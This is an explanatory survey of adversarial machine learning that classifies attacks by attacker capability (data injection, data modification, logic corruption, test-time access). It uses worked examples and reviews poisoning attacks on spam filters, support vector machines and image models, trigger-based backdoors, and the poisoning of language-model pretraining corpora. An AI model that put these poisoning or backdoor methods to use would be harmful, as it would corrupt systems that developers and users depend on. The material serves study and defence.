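# Attacks on machine learning classified by what the attacker can change: data injection, data modification, logic corruption and test-time access

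## How a model is trained, and what an attacker's capability is

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Spam filters, malware detectors and the camera software in cars learn their behaviour from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. An attacker with access to the examples can change what such a system does without touching its code. Even without that access, an attacker can look for inputs that the system gets wrong. One common way to classify these attacks is by what the attacker can do. During training, an attacker may add examples, alter existing ones or tamper with the learning algorithm. After training, the attacker can only choose inputs, send queries or inspect the finished model. How useful each of these abilities is depends on how developers build the model.

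### From examples to parameters

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning, take the case of a developer who wants a program that sorts executable files into malicious and benign. The developer collects many files that somebody has already marked as one or the other, describes each file by a list of numbers (its features), and passes the numbers and the marks to a learning algorithm. Learning from inputs that come with the right answer attached goes by the name of supervised learning. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, put the whole operation on one line:

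$$\theta \leftarrow \text{train}(f, X, y, r)$$

$X$ stands for the inputs, here the feature lists of all the collected files, and $y$ for the labels, one per file. $f$ is the model family, the kind of function the developer chooses before seeing any results, such as a straight-line boundary or a neural network with a given number of layers. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that pick out one of the many functions in the family. $r$ is the randomness in training. Most training procedures for neural networks start from random values of $\theta$, and many use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Two runs with the same $f$, $X$ and $y$ but a different $r$ will usually end with somewhat different parameters.

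To find $\theta$, the procedure needs a measure of error. This is the loss $\ell$, which is large when a prediction is far from the label. The procedure searches for parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the prediction for the $i$-th input when the parameters are $\theta$. What the developer really wants is a small loss on files that turn up later. Nobody knows the distribution of those files, so the average over the training set has to stand in for it. That substitution is where a good deal of the trouble starts, because every training example contributes a term to the sum, and whoever supplies examples therefore has some influence on $\theta$. The loss function is open to interference too. It belongs to the procedure *train*, and someone who can edit it can change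 what counts as an error.

To make the developer end up with a different $\theta$, an attacker must change something to the right of the arrow in the formula or overwrite $\theta$ after training. An attacker who can do neither has to leave $\theta$ as it is and change the inputs to the trained model.

### The pipeline around the formula

In practice, developers build $X$ by collecting raw material (files, photographs, network traffic) and preprocessing it into features. An attacker may be able to change only the raw material, in which case a change has an effect only if it survives preprocessing. Inputs and labels may also come from different sources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes malware platforms where anyone, including an attacker, can submit files, while the labels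 come from antivirus signatures or some other external method. Such an attacker can add inputs to $X$ but has no direct control over $y$.

What an attacker can change also depends on who runs the training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several arrangements. A developer who trains from scratch controls the procedure but often gathers the data from outside sources. In fine-tuning, the developer downloads a model that someone else trained, keeps the part that turns inputs into features, and trains only a final classifying layer, so any fault in the downloaded part carries over. In a third arrangement, a customer with too little computing power sends the dataset to an outside firm and gets back a finished model, or only the right to query one. The customer can check the model's accuracy on examples it kept back, but the firm had control over everything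 in the formula during training.

Developers similarly check their own models by setting aside labelled examples that play no part in training and measuring how often the model gets them right. The result is a fair estimate of later performance only if the training data, the reserved data and the inputs in use all come from the same distribution. Papernot and colleagues point out that most attacks break this condition by shifting the distribution during either training or use. The estimate is also only an average. A malware detector that is right 99.9% of the time still errs on one file in a thousand, and an attacker can look for the files it gets wrong.

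After these checks the model goes into use. Its parameters stay fixed, and the system applies $f_\theta$ to new inputs. In a self-driving car, a camera takes a picture, software converts it to pixel values, the model computes the probability that the picture contains a stop sign, and that probability determines whether the car brakes. An attacker might paint over the sign, alter the pixels on their way to the model, or interfere with the output before it reaches the brakes. Only the first two change the model's inputs. Writers on security call this period the test phase, inference or deployment. "Test phase" is a little misleading, since it covers every later use of the model and not just the developer's own checks. Some systems also continue training while in use, so their training and test phases overlap.

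### Goal, knowledge and capability

A claim that a system is secure needs a threat model, which states assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of security is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. A defender who specifies no attacker can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, while a claim of security against every conceivable attacker fails because one of them could simply overwrite $\theta$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, also warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, because the rate at which a planted backdoor fires and the rate at which a visible patch spoils a task measure different risks.

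*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) treats an attack as an optimisation problem, which is probably the clearest way to separate the parts of a threat model. The goal is the quantity the attacker wants to maximise, such as the number of malicious files that pass as benign. The capability is the set of changes the attacker can choose from. The attacker's knowledge determines how well they can predict which of those changes will work best.

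Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker may know into the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm with its loss, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker always knows something. For example, a person attacking a network that tells animals apart knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training set contained pictures of animals.

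Capability is what the attacker can read, write or query in the system. Biggio and Roli first ask whether the attacker can manipulate both training and test data or only test data, and then what constraints apply to the manipulation. For example, a malware author may rearrange a program's code to evade a detector, but the program must still run and do its damage, which rules out most possible changes to the file. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) defines capability by the types and amounts of data and features that an attacker can alter. For training data, the usual measure of amount is the contamination rate, the share of the training set under the attacker's control. An attacker who controls 20 of 1,000 training examples has a contamination rate of 2%.

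Writers define "capability" differently. Chakraborty and colleagues define adversarial capabilities as the amount of information available to the attacker, which most other writers call knowledge. The two are easy to confuse because reading is something an attacker does, and it produces knowledge. But an attacker can also learn the model family from a published paper without any access to the system, and keeping the design secret reduces an attacker's knowledge without removing any write access.

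An attacker who extracts a model from a phone can have high knowledge but low capability. Companies train large models in data centres, compress them and ship them to phones, where, as Papernot and colleagues note, reverse engineering may let an adversary recover the internals. A phone's owner who recovers them completely knows $f$ and $\theta$, and can compute which inputs the model gets wrong. But the owner can overwrite the parameters only in their own copy. Against the copies on other people's phones, the owner can only choose inputs.

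In the reverse case, reported by Cinà and colleagues, a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, labelled as Jewish baby strollers, to poison Google's image search. The group only needed to put pairs of image and label where the system would collect them, without knowing anything about the model, its parameters or the rest of its data. In the formula, they could write to both $X$ and $y$. They may well have added little compared with everything else the search engine collects, but the phone's owner, despite all that knowledge, does not have this kind of access.

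### What attackers want, and the basic types of attack

An attacker's goals fall into categories long used in computer security. An attack on integrity causes wrong outputs that benefit the attacker while the system otherwise works normally. For example, a malware detector might pass one malicious file as benign but still catch the rest. An attack on availability makes the system useless to its legitimate users. If a detector flags half of all harmless files, its users will soon turn it off. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model that the owner meant to keep private.

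Integrity and availability can overlap. Papernot and colleagues give the example of inputs that force a self-driving car to stop immediately, blocking a whole highway. The model's wrong output is a failure of integrity that also causes a failure of availability.

Poisoning is any attack that changes the model by interfering with its training data or training process, so that a different $\theta$ comes out. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower the model's accuracy overall. Targeted poisoning aims at errors on a few chosen inputs, which the attacker leaves unaltered; the model is at fault when it meets them, and its accuracy elsewhere may hardly suffer. (The word "targeted" needs some care. Chakraborty and colleagues speak of targeted misclassification when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, whatever the input.)

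A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. In the standard version, the attacker puts a small patch on some training images and gives them all the same label. The model learns to associate the patch strongly with that label, and at test time it gives the label to any image with the patch. It classifies images without the patch as usual, so the developer's accuracy check is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The attacker has to act both in training, to plant the association, and at test time, to present the trigger.

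Evasion leaves the model alone. The attacker takes an input $x$ that the model classifies correctly and looks for a change $\delta$, within whatever limits apply, such that

$$f_\theta(x + \delta) \neq f_\theta(x)$$

The altered input is called an adversarial example. Changes to an image often must not be noticeable to a person, and changes to malware must leave the program working.

Attacks on privacy at test time typically rely on querying the model. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training set. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to try to recover its parameters or build a close copy of it.

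### A classifier with one feature

Real models have too many parameters for anyone to trace an attack's effect by hand, so this example uses a much smaller one. Each input is a single number between 0 and 10, and there are two classes, A and B, with 100 training examples each. The class A examples have a mean of 2, with ten of them at 0, and the class B examples have a mean of 8, with ten of them at 6.

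| Class | Examples | Mean | Sum of all values | Group of ten | Sum of the other ninety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 200 | at 0 | 200 |
| B | 100 | 8 | 800 | at 6 | 740 |

Training consists of taking the mean of each class and putting the boundary $t$ halfway between them:

$$t = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{200}{100} + \frac{800}{100}\right) = \frac{2 + 8}{2} = 5$$

The model labels inputs below 5 as A and inputs above 5 as B, so it labels 4.2 as A and 6.5 as B. In the training formula, $f$ is the family of all rules with a single boundary, $X$ is the list of 200 numbers, $y$ is the list of 200 letters, and $\theta$ is just $t$. There is no $r$ because the same data always give the same boundary.

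The data affect $t$ only through the sum and the number of examples in each class. The individual values of the other ninety examples in a class don't matter, as long as they add up to the sum in the table. Training examples and test inputs must both lie between 0 and 10, which limits how far any one example can move a mean.

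## The classification and its later versions

The division of training attacks into data injection, data modification and logic corruption comes from two surveys, from 2016 and 2018. Both build on an older, coarser scheme that divides attackers by whether they influence training. Later writers have mostly kept the idea but changed the boundaries between classes, so the same attack can belong to different classes in different schemes.

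### Causative and exploratory attacks

Marco Barreno and others introduced the older split between causative and exploratory attacks in 2006. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2011 workshop paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that shares its title with the NIST taxonomy, describes it more fully. In a causative attack, the attacker alters the training process by influencing the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker sends inputs to the trained system, without altering its training, to evade it or learn something about it. Huang and colleagues also classify attacks by the kind of harm they cause and how narrowly they are targeted, but they describe only the causative/exploratory split as the attacker's capability.

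They treat an attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$. The attacker chooses a procedure $A^{(train)}$ for contaminating the training data and a procedure $A^{(eval)}$ for contaminating the data the model meets later. $H$ then produces a model from the contaminated training set, and the model's predictions on the contaminated evaluation data are compared with the right answers. An exploratory attack doesn't use $A^{(train)}$. A causative attacker can usually use both procedures, so a causative attack is more an extension of an exploratory attack than its opposite. One exception is a spammer who poisons a filter so that it blocks a victim's ordinary mail, which the spammer can't control.

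Only the defender can change $H$ at any step of the game. The game therefore doesn't cover an outside firm that trains a customer's model with a doctored loss function. The category of logic corruption, introduced five years later, covers this case.

Huang and colleagues subdivided causative attacks by what limits the attacker. In their insertion model, the attacker has unlimited control over a small number of data points. For example, a spammer can write any message but can get only a limited number into the filter's training set. In their alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the points, but only to a limited degree. Their example is a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like, with one data point per time window. The attacker can't add windows and can only raise the numbers in existing ones by sending extra traffic through the network.

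The earlier terms "insertion" and "alteration" correspond poorly to injection and modification. Huang and colleagues allow the insertion attacker to replace existing data points as well as add new ones. An attacker who replaces 20 stored examples with 20 of their own is therefore inserting by the 2011 definition and modifying by the later ones.

### Two surveys, three classes

Papernot and colleagues define capability broadly, as both the actions and the information available to the attacker. In the training phase, the simplest and "arguably weakest" attack, in their view, is to obtain some or all of the training data, or a summary of it, which the attacker can use to build a substitute for the victim's model. They then name two strategies for altering the model. The first is to alter the training data, either by inserting new inputs (injection) or by changing the existing data directly (modification).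 The second is to tamper with the learning algorithm, which they call logic corruption. They regard this as very powerful and hard to defend against, because whoever alters the learning logic controls the model. They add that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, an attacker may change the environment in which the program acts.

Papernot and colleagues give these definitions in one paragraph and make little use of them afterwards. They group published attacks on training by whether the attacker manipulates labels or inputs, and their review contains no case of logic corruption. The definitions also leave out removing examples, though later in the survey poisoning means inserting, editing or removing points.

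Chakraborty and colleagues turned the paragraph into a numbered list of three:

1. **Data injection.** The attacker has no access to the training data or to the learning algorithm, but can add new data to the training set.
2. **Data modification.** The attacker has no access to the learning algorithm, but has full access to the training data and changes it before training.
3. **Logic corruption.** The attacker can meddle with the learning algorithm.

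Chakraborty and colleagues again list reading first and rank it as weakest, but they drop the remark about reinforcement learning. More significantly, their first two definitions now include what the attacker lacks. They describe three attackers in order of increasing access, whereas Papernot and colleagues name three actions without specifying who might perform them.

This is neater, but it leaves out some ordinary attackers. Someone who can rewrite 5% of the stored examples lacks full access to the training data. Someone who can add examples and has read all the others has more access than the injection attacker but can't modify anything. Research on poisoning often assumes this second attacker. Papernot and colleagues note that the attacks on training inputs in their review assume knowledge of the learning algorithm and the training set, and at least two of those attacks only insert points.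 Taken literally, the 2018 definition would exclude these insertion attacks from data injection. It is sensible to read "access" as write access, so that an injection attacker may know anything about the existing data as long as they can't change it.

### A test for sorting cases

Neither survey gives a rule for doubtful cases, but the training formula suggests one:

$$\theta \leftarrow \text{train}(f, X, y, r)$$

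Chakraborty and colleagues introduce this formula to define white-box and black-box attacks. They never connect it with their three classes, so the test below is this report's interpretation of the formula. $X$ and $y$ can be treated as one table with a row for each training example.

- Injection appends rows to $(X, y)$ and leaves the existing rows as they were.
- Modification overwrites or deletes existing rows.
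- Logic corruption overwrites $\text{train}$, $f$ or $r$.

In the classifier with one feature, an injection attacker adds a 201st number and its letter. A modification attacker changes a number or letter in one of the 200 existing rows, or deletes a row. A logic corruption attacker changes the instruction that puts the boundary halfway between the two means.

Most cases are then easy to classify. Relabelling an example overwrites an entry in $y$, so it is modification. Editing the loss function changes $\text{train}$, and fixing the random starting values changes $r$, so both are logic corruption. Choosing the order of the examples is a less obvious case. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples in random order, and an attacker who chooses the order changes no row. By the test this is logic corruption, although it looks like tampering with data.

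The test needs a baseline that defines which rows are "existing". The natural one is the training set $D$ that the developer would have had without the attacker. If $D'$ is the set the developer actually trains on, then injection means that $D'$ contains every row of $D$ plus some extra rows. In the traffic detector example, the attacker only sends traffic and never opens the stored table. But a time window that would have recorded, say, 100 units now records 110, so a row of $D$ is missing from $D'$ and the attack counts as modification. It would not count as modification under the 2018 wording, because this attacker has far less than full access to the training data.

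A developer usually can't tell from the finished dataset whether an attacker injected data or modified it. Suppose the dataset holds 980 clean examples and 20 poisoned ones. The attacker may have added 20 examples to a set of 980, or replaced 20 examples in a set of 1,000. The contamination rate is 2% either way. Cinà and colleagues write the poisoned training set as a union, $D' = D \cup D_p$, where $D$ is the clean samples in it and $D_p$ is the poisoning samples. This notation fits both cases. In the second case, however, the developer has also lost 20 clean examples, and the effect of that loss depends on which examples they were.

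None of the three classes covers an attacker who uses write access to overwrite $\theta$, because overwriting it changes nothing to the right of the arrow.

### The six capabilities in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues do have a class for that attacker. Their taxonomy lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, and separately treats systems that generate text or images. The first two columns of the table below follow their list, and the last two, which are not part of the NIST taxonomy, apply the sorting test to it.

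| NIST capability | What it covers | Class in the three-part scheme | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or modifying training samples | Data injection and data modification | Rows of $(X, y)$ |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker does not control the labels of poisoned samples | A limit on injection and modification | $X$ but not $y$ |
| Source code control | Changing the algorithm's code, including its random number generator or third-party libraries | Logic corruption | $\text{train}$, $f$ or $r$ |
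| Model control | Planting a trigger in the parameters, or sending malicious updates in federated learning | None | $\theta$, or a contribution to it |
| Testing data control | Altering inputs to the deployed model | None (test phase) | The input $x$ to $f_\theta$ |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and receiving predictions | None (test phase) | The output $f_\theta(x)$ |

The taxonomy merges insertion and modification into a single capability. This probably suits its purpose of linking each type of attack to the capabilities it requires, because many poisoning attacks could use either one, and listing them separately would have doubled most of the links. But a developer who accepts public submissions and guards the stored data well can't tell from this list whether someone who can only submit data could carry out a given attack.

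Label limit is unusual in the list because it describes something the attacker can't do. It separates clean-label poisoning from the other attacks. The three-class scheme has no place for it, but it works well as a qualifier for injection and modification, each of which can occur with or without control of the labels. For example, an attacker on the malware platforms described in the previous section can inject data but can't control its labels.

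Source code control corresponds roughly to logic corruption. The two differ most when a customer pays an outside firm to train a model, because a dishonest firm can run its own code instead of modifying someone else's. Vassilev and colleagues still classify this case as source code control. The mention of third-party libraries shows that an attacker may reach the training procedure without entering the developer's systems.

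Model control is the main addition. In federated learning, many devices each train a copy of a model on their own data and send the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can send any numbers, including ones that don't come from training on any data. A separate class for this seems better than counting it as logic corruption. Although the participant has ignored the prescribed procedure, the server's algorithm still runs as designed, and the attacker supplies only one of many contributions, which is much less power than the phrase "altering the learning algorithm" suggests.

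The NIST taxonomy also lets one attacker combine several capabilities. A backdoor attack normally requires both training data control and testing data control, but if a dishonest firm does the training, source code control can replace training data control. The taxonomy therefore describes backdoors more accurately than the classification by Chakraborty and colleagues, which presents the attackers as alternatives.

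The six capabilities do not include read access. Vassilev and colleagues say that being able to read data, code or parameters may be crucial for stronger white-box attacks, even when the attacker can't modify any of them, but they treat this access as part of the attacker's knowledge.

### Other ways of drawing the lines

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, sort attackers by their access to the training set, keeping "read" as a category alongside "none", "add" and "modify". "Add" corresponds to data injection and "modify" to data modification, which includes attacks where the attacker can change only certain features or only the label. They rate the attacker's knowledge of the model on a separate scale, from black box to "transparent box", where the attacker also knows the defences in place.

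The access scale does not cover changes to the learning algorithm. This may be because Rosenberg and colleagues write mostly about attackers such as malware authors, who target a vendor's product from outside. In their tables of attacks, the default value is "none".

The four values are not cumulative, although they look like steps on a scale. The extremists who fed mislabelled pictures to Google's image search could add data without being able to read the dataset. Someone with a leaked copy of a dataset can only read it. A list of separate permissions would describe both attackers better than a position on a scale.

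Cinà and colleagues first distinguish attacks by who trains the model. When the developer trains it, the attacker alters part of the data the developer collects. When an outside firm trains it, the attacker is either the firm itself or someone who intercepts its exchange with the customer. The customer never finds out which data went into the model, so the difference between injection, modification and logic corruption has little practical meaning for them.

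Cinà and colleagues classify attacks on data by which columns of the table change, whereas the sorting test classifies them by what happens to the rows. A label-flip attack changes only $y$, and a clean-label attack changes only $X$. Classifying by column has a practical advantage because developers know in advance who trains their model and who assigns the labels, but can't know whether a future attacker will append rows or overwrite them. However, it doesn't distinguish a public upload form from a compromised database, and the two need quite different precautions.

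The most formal version is also the most recent. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, define security as cryptographers do, through a game with exact rules. In their game, an algorithm called LEARN turns a body of data (the corpus) into a model, and an algorithm called INFER turns the model, a prompt and some surrounding context into a result. A set named ATK lists the attacker's permissions:

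- `see_model`: look at the model that LEARN produces
- `inject_learn`: interfere with the corpus
- `inject_infer`: choose the context at test time
- `black_box`: query the model

Training proceeds in rounds, for instance pre-training and then fine-tuning. In each round the game draws an honest corpus and lets the attacker propose a different one. If `inject_learn` is in ATK for that round, LEARN runs on the attacker's corpus, and otherwise on the honest one. The attacker then picks a prompt, and wins if the result fails a condition $\phi$ that defines acceptable results. Even without an attacker the system fails some of the time. If it gives acceptable results with probability at least $p$, the attacker's advantage is

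$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1 - p)$$

and the system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has an advantage above some small $\varepsilon$.

ATK is a set, so it can contain any combination of permissions. Because `inject_learn` applies round by round, the game can represent an attacker who reaches only the fine-tuning data, which none of the older schemes can do as precisely. Its treatment of data is cruder. Villa and colleagues describe `inject_learn` as the ability to add chosen input, but their pseudocode lets the attacker replace the entire corpus. The game therefore does not distinguish injection from modification, and it has no contamination rate.

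An attacker this strong could train the model on the claim that elephants can fly, then win by asking it whether they can. Villa and colleagues exclude such trivial wins with a second condition, $\psi$, which they want to depend on how the attacker's corpus differs from the honest one. $\psi$ could set limits that the permissions in ATK do not. For example, it could disqualify anyone who drops an honest row, which would bring injection back as a separate class, or anyone who changes more than 2% of the rows.

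LEARN is part of the system's definition, and no permission lets the attacker edit it. The 2011 game had the same gap. A proof of security in this framework would not cover an attacker who had tampered with the training code.

### Objections to the scheme

Chakraborty and colleagues define capability as information, which invites the objection that the scheme confuses what attackers can do with what they know. Their three classes still describe things an attacker can do.

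In *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues (2020) cite the 2018 definition and reword the classes to fit it. In their version, an attacker who knows the training dataset but not the algorithm can modify the data, and an attacker who knows the algorithm's internals can carry out logic corruption. This can't be right, because the phone owner in the previous section knows the whole model but can't change anybody else's copy.

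The solution is to define the classes by what the attacker can write and to record the attacker's knowledge separately, as Huang and colleagues, Rosenberg and colleagues, and Vassilev and colleagues do. A threat model can list read access under either capability or knowledge, and the choice matters little as long as read access is listed.

Another complaint is that "injection" and similar words are now also used for changes to test inputs. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) describes attackers who insert a few bytes with no function into a malicious program so that a detector lets it through. The bytes are added to a test input, and the training set is unchanged. The `inject_infer` permission of Villa and colleagues also belongs to the test phase, as does prompt injection, the now common name for planting instructions in text that a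 language model will read.

Naming the object resolves these cases, since data injection adds rows to a training set. The older use of "insertion" by Huang and colleagues is more confusing because the object is the same and only the operation differs. A reader comparing two poisoning results should check whether the training set grows as poisoned examples go in. If its size stays fixed, the attacker is replacing examples, whatever the paper calls it.

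The last objection is that real attackers rarely have the access the scheme assumes. Aryal and colleagues remark that researchers have examined poisoning less closely because they consider access to training data unlikely, and their own survey covers only evasion. Cinà and colleagues, however, cite surveys of practitioners by Kumar and others (2020) and Grosse and others (2023) to support their claim that poisoning is industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning. They also list incidents, including those involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay (which picked up offensive statements from its users), similar chatbots in Chinese and Korean, and the poisoning of a search engine's auto-complete feature.

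Concern among practitioners is weak evidence of how often attackers have access. The incidents are better evidence, but in all of them members of the public supplied new data through a channel open to everybody. As far as Cinà and colleagues report, nobody altered stored records or training code. The objection is therefore somewhat persuasive for modification and logic corruption, but barely persuasive for injection. Chakraborty and colleagues define the injection attacker as having no access to the training data, so the rarity of such access doesn't suggest that injection is rare.

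How realistic an attack is depends on the system as much as on the attack's class. SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, served individuals and small organisations, who had no reason to mislabel their own mail. Huang and colleagues therefore judged it unrealistic to assume that users would label spam as legitimate, and studied attack messages that a user would mark as spam anyway. They add that many users of a web-based mail service may be malicious and may mislabel messages on purpose. Both kinds of attack inject data, but an attacker who also controls the labels is plausible only in the web-based service.

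## Data injection: adding examples to the training set

Anyone can inject training data by emailing a company whose spam filter trains on incoming mail, uploading a file to a malware platform, or publishing a web page that a crawler collects. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, distinguish active injection, where the attacker sends samples directly to whoever gathers the data, from passive injection, where the attacker puts poisoned material on the web and waits for it to be collected. They consider both more realistic than changing existing data, which normally requires breaking into the developer's database.

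Because an injection attacker leaves the existing examples as they were, every clean example still contributes its term to the loss, and the attacker can only try to outweigh it. (Changing a web page that a dataset already lists is data modification.)

In the classifier with one feature, suppose the attacker adds ten points at 10, the highest value allowed, and labels them A. Class A now has 110 examples with a sum of 300, so its mean rises from 2 to 2.73 and the boundary moves from 5 to 5.36. The contamination rate is 10 in 210, or 4.8%. Less conspicuous points have less effect:

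| Ten added points | Mean that changes | New boundary |
|---|---|---|
| At 10, labelled A | A: 2 to 2.73 | 5.36 |
| At 6, labelled A | A: 2 to 2.36 | 5.18 |
| At 10, labelled B | B: 8 to 8.18 | 5.09 |

The last row is a clean-label attack, since 10 does belong to class B. This attacker achieves only a quarter of the effect without control of the labels.

Even the strongest of the three attacks does little damage. Only inputs between 5 and 5.36 change class, and the model still correctly classifies the ten B examples at 6. To push the boundary past 6, the attacker would need 34 points at 10 labelled A, a contamination rate of 14.5%. More clean data would weaken the attack. With 1,000 examples per class and the same means, the original ten points would move the boundary only to 5.04.

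### Two nested optimisation problems

Here the attacker can find the best point by inspection. In general, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem that contains another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}},\, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

$D$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ is the set of added points, and $L$ is the average loss. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the developer looks for parameters that fit the clean and added data together. In the outer problem, the attacker tries to make those parameters perform badly on $D_{\text{val}}$, a separate set of examples that represents future inputs. For targeted poisoning, the attacker replaces the outer loss with one that measures success on the chosen input.

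A budget $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker add at most $\varepsilon n$ points to a training set of $n$ clean examples. The contamination rate is the added points' share of the combined set, so using the full budget gives a rate of 2.9% when $\varepsilon = 3\%$ and 50% when $\varepsilon = 100\%$.

For the one-feature classifier, the inner problem has a formula for its answer. A deep network has none, so an attacker who wants to know how good a candidate $D_p$ is has to train the network on it. Trying candidates at random would take far too many training runs. The attacker would rather have a gradient, which shows how to change each added point to increase the damage:

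$$\frac{\partial L(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*)}{\partial D_p} = \frac{\partial L(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*)}{\partial \theta^*}\;\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial D_p}$$

The first factor is easy to compute. The second is how the trained parameters would shift if an added point changed slightly. Computing it exactly involves inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with 10 million parameters, the Hessian has 100 trillion entries. The training loss of a deep network also has many minima, so the developer may end up with different parameters from those the attacker planned for.

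Lu and colleagues estimate the necessary product without writing out the matrix. They also train a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones. This network can produce thousands at once, whereas most earlier methods built them one by one. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their attack on a small convolutional network took 75 hours. An older method that follows the gradient back through the training steps took 2,153 hours, about three months, and did less damage.

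Maximising the developer's own training loss simplifies the attacker's problem by removing the conflict between the two objectives, but it may not reduce the model's accuracy, because added points that are hard to fit do not necessarily worsen predictions on other inputs. In the MNIST experiments, this version of the attack slightly raised the convolutional network's accuracy.

### Attacks from 2008 to 2018

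The first well-known injection attack did not require gradients. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried to make the SpamBayes filter block legitimate mail by sending it emails that contained an entire dictionary. They assumed that the filter would train on these emails, correctly labeled as spam, and that the attacker controlled the body of each email but not its headers.

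SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the fraction of spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the same fraction for legitimate emails. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a default, then combines the most informative scores to classify the email as spam, legitimate or unsure.

In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, a word that occurs in 5 spam and 50 legitimate emails has a score of 0.09, which is strong evidence that an email is legitimate. After the attacker adds 101 dictionary emails, the word occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam emails and its score rises to 0.68. A more common word, found in 200 spam and 2,000 legitimate emails, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.13. The attack therefore works mainly through rarer words, and a dictionary contains many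 of them.

In each experiment, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, plus 101 attack emails. Attack emails containing the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet newsgroups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. This list worked better than an ordinary English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

The attack was less subtle than a contamination rate of 1% suggests, because the attack emails were enormous. At 2% of messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so the attacker controlled about 86% of the words in the training set.

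A second, focused attack aims to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words it will contain and sends spam full of them. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 emails tested. This attacker has the same capability as the dictionary attacker but knows more, so can use much shorter emails.

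In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) introduced a way to use gradients to choose which point to add. A support vector machine draws a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between two classes, and the examples nearest the gap determine its position. Because the optimal boundary satisfies known equations, an attacker can calculate how it would shift if an added point moved. Biggio and colleagues start with a point and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the error on validation data. The method can stop at a local peak in the error, but they found that it reliably reached good peaks and significantly increased the test error. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later account of the attack, states explicitly that the attacker does nothing at test time.

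*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, notes that a single added point could reduce accuracy considerably. According to Lu and colleagues, however, the training set held only 100 images of the digits 1 and 7. They repeated the attack on larger training sets with the proportion of poison fixed at 3%, and it became weaker as the sets grew. The attack also requires full knowledge of the algorithm and the training data, although Chakraborty and colleagues think an attacker could often collect a substitute dataset from the same distribution.

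*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen et al., 2017) describes an attack that requires neither knowledge of the model nor optimisation. The attacker adds a few dozen images that carry a trigger, all with the same wrong label. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so almost nothing in the training set contradicts the association between the trigger and that label.

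A year later, *Poison Frogs!* by Shafahi and others described an attack that needs neither wrong labels nor a trigger. The attacker picks one test image, the target, and wants the model to assign it to a different class, the base class. The attacker takes an ordinary image of the base class and alters its pixels slightly, until a neural network computes nearly the same internal features for it as for the target. A person still sees the base class and labels the image accordingly. Because the features are so similar, training on that label tends to make the model assign the target to the base class as well. The attack therefore suits someone who can submit images but can't choose their labels. But the attacker needs to know the target in advance and have a good idea of the features the victim's network will use.

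### 250 documents in a pretraining corpus

Developers pretrain large language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Earlier work on poisoning this stage assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, which very few attackers could get into a corpus. Under this assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

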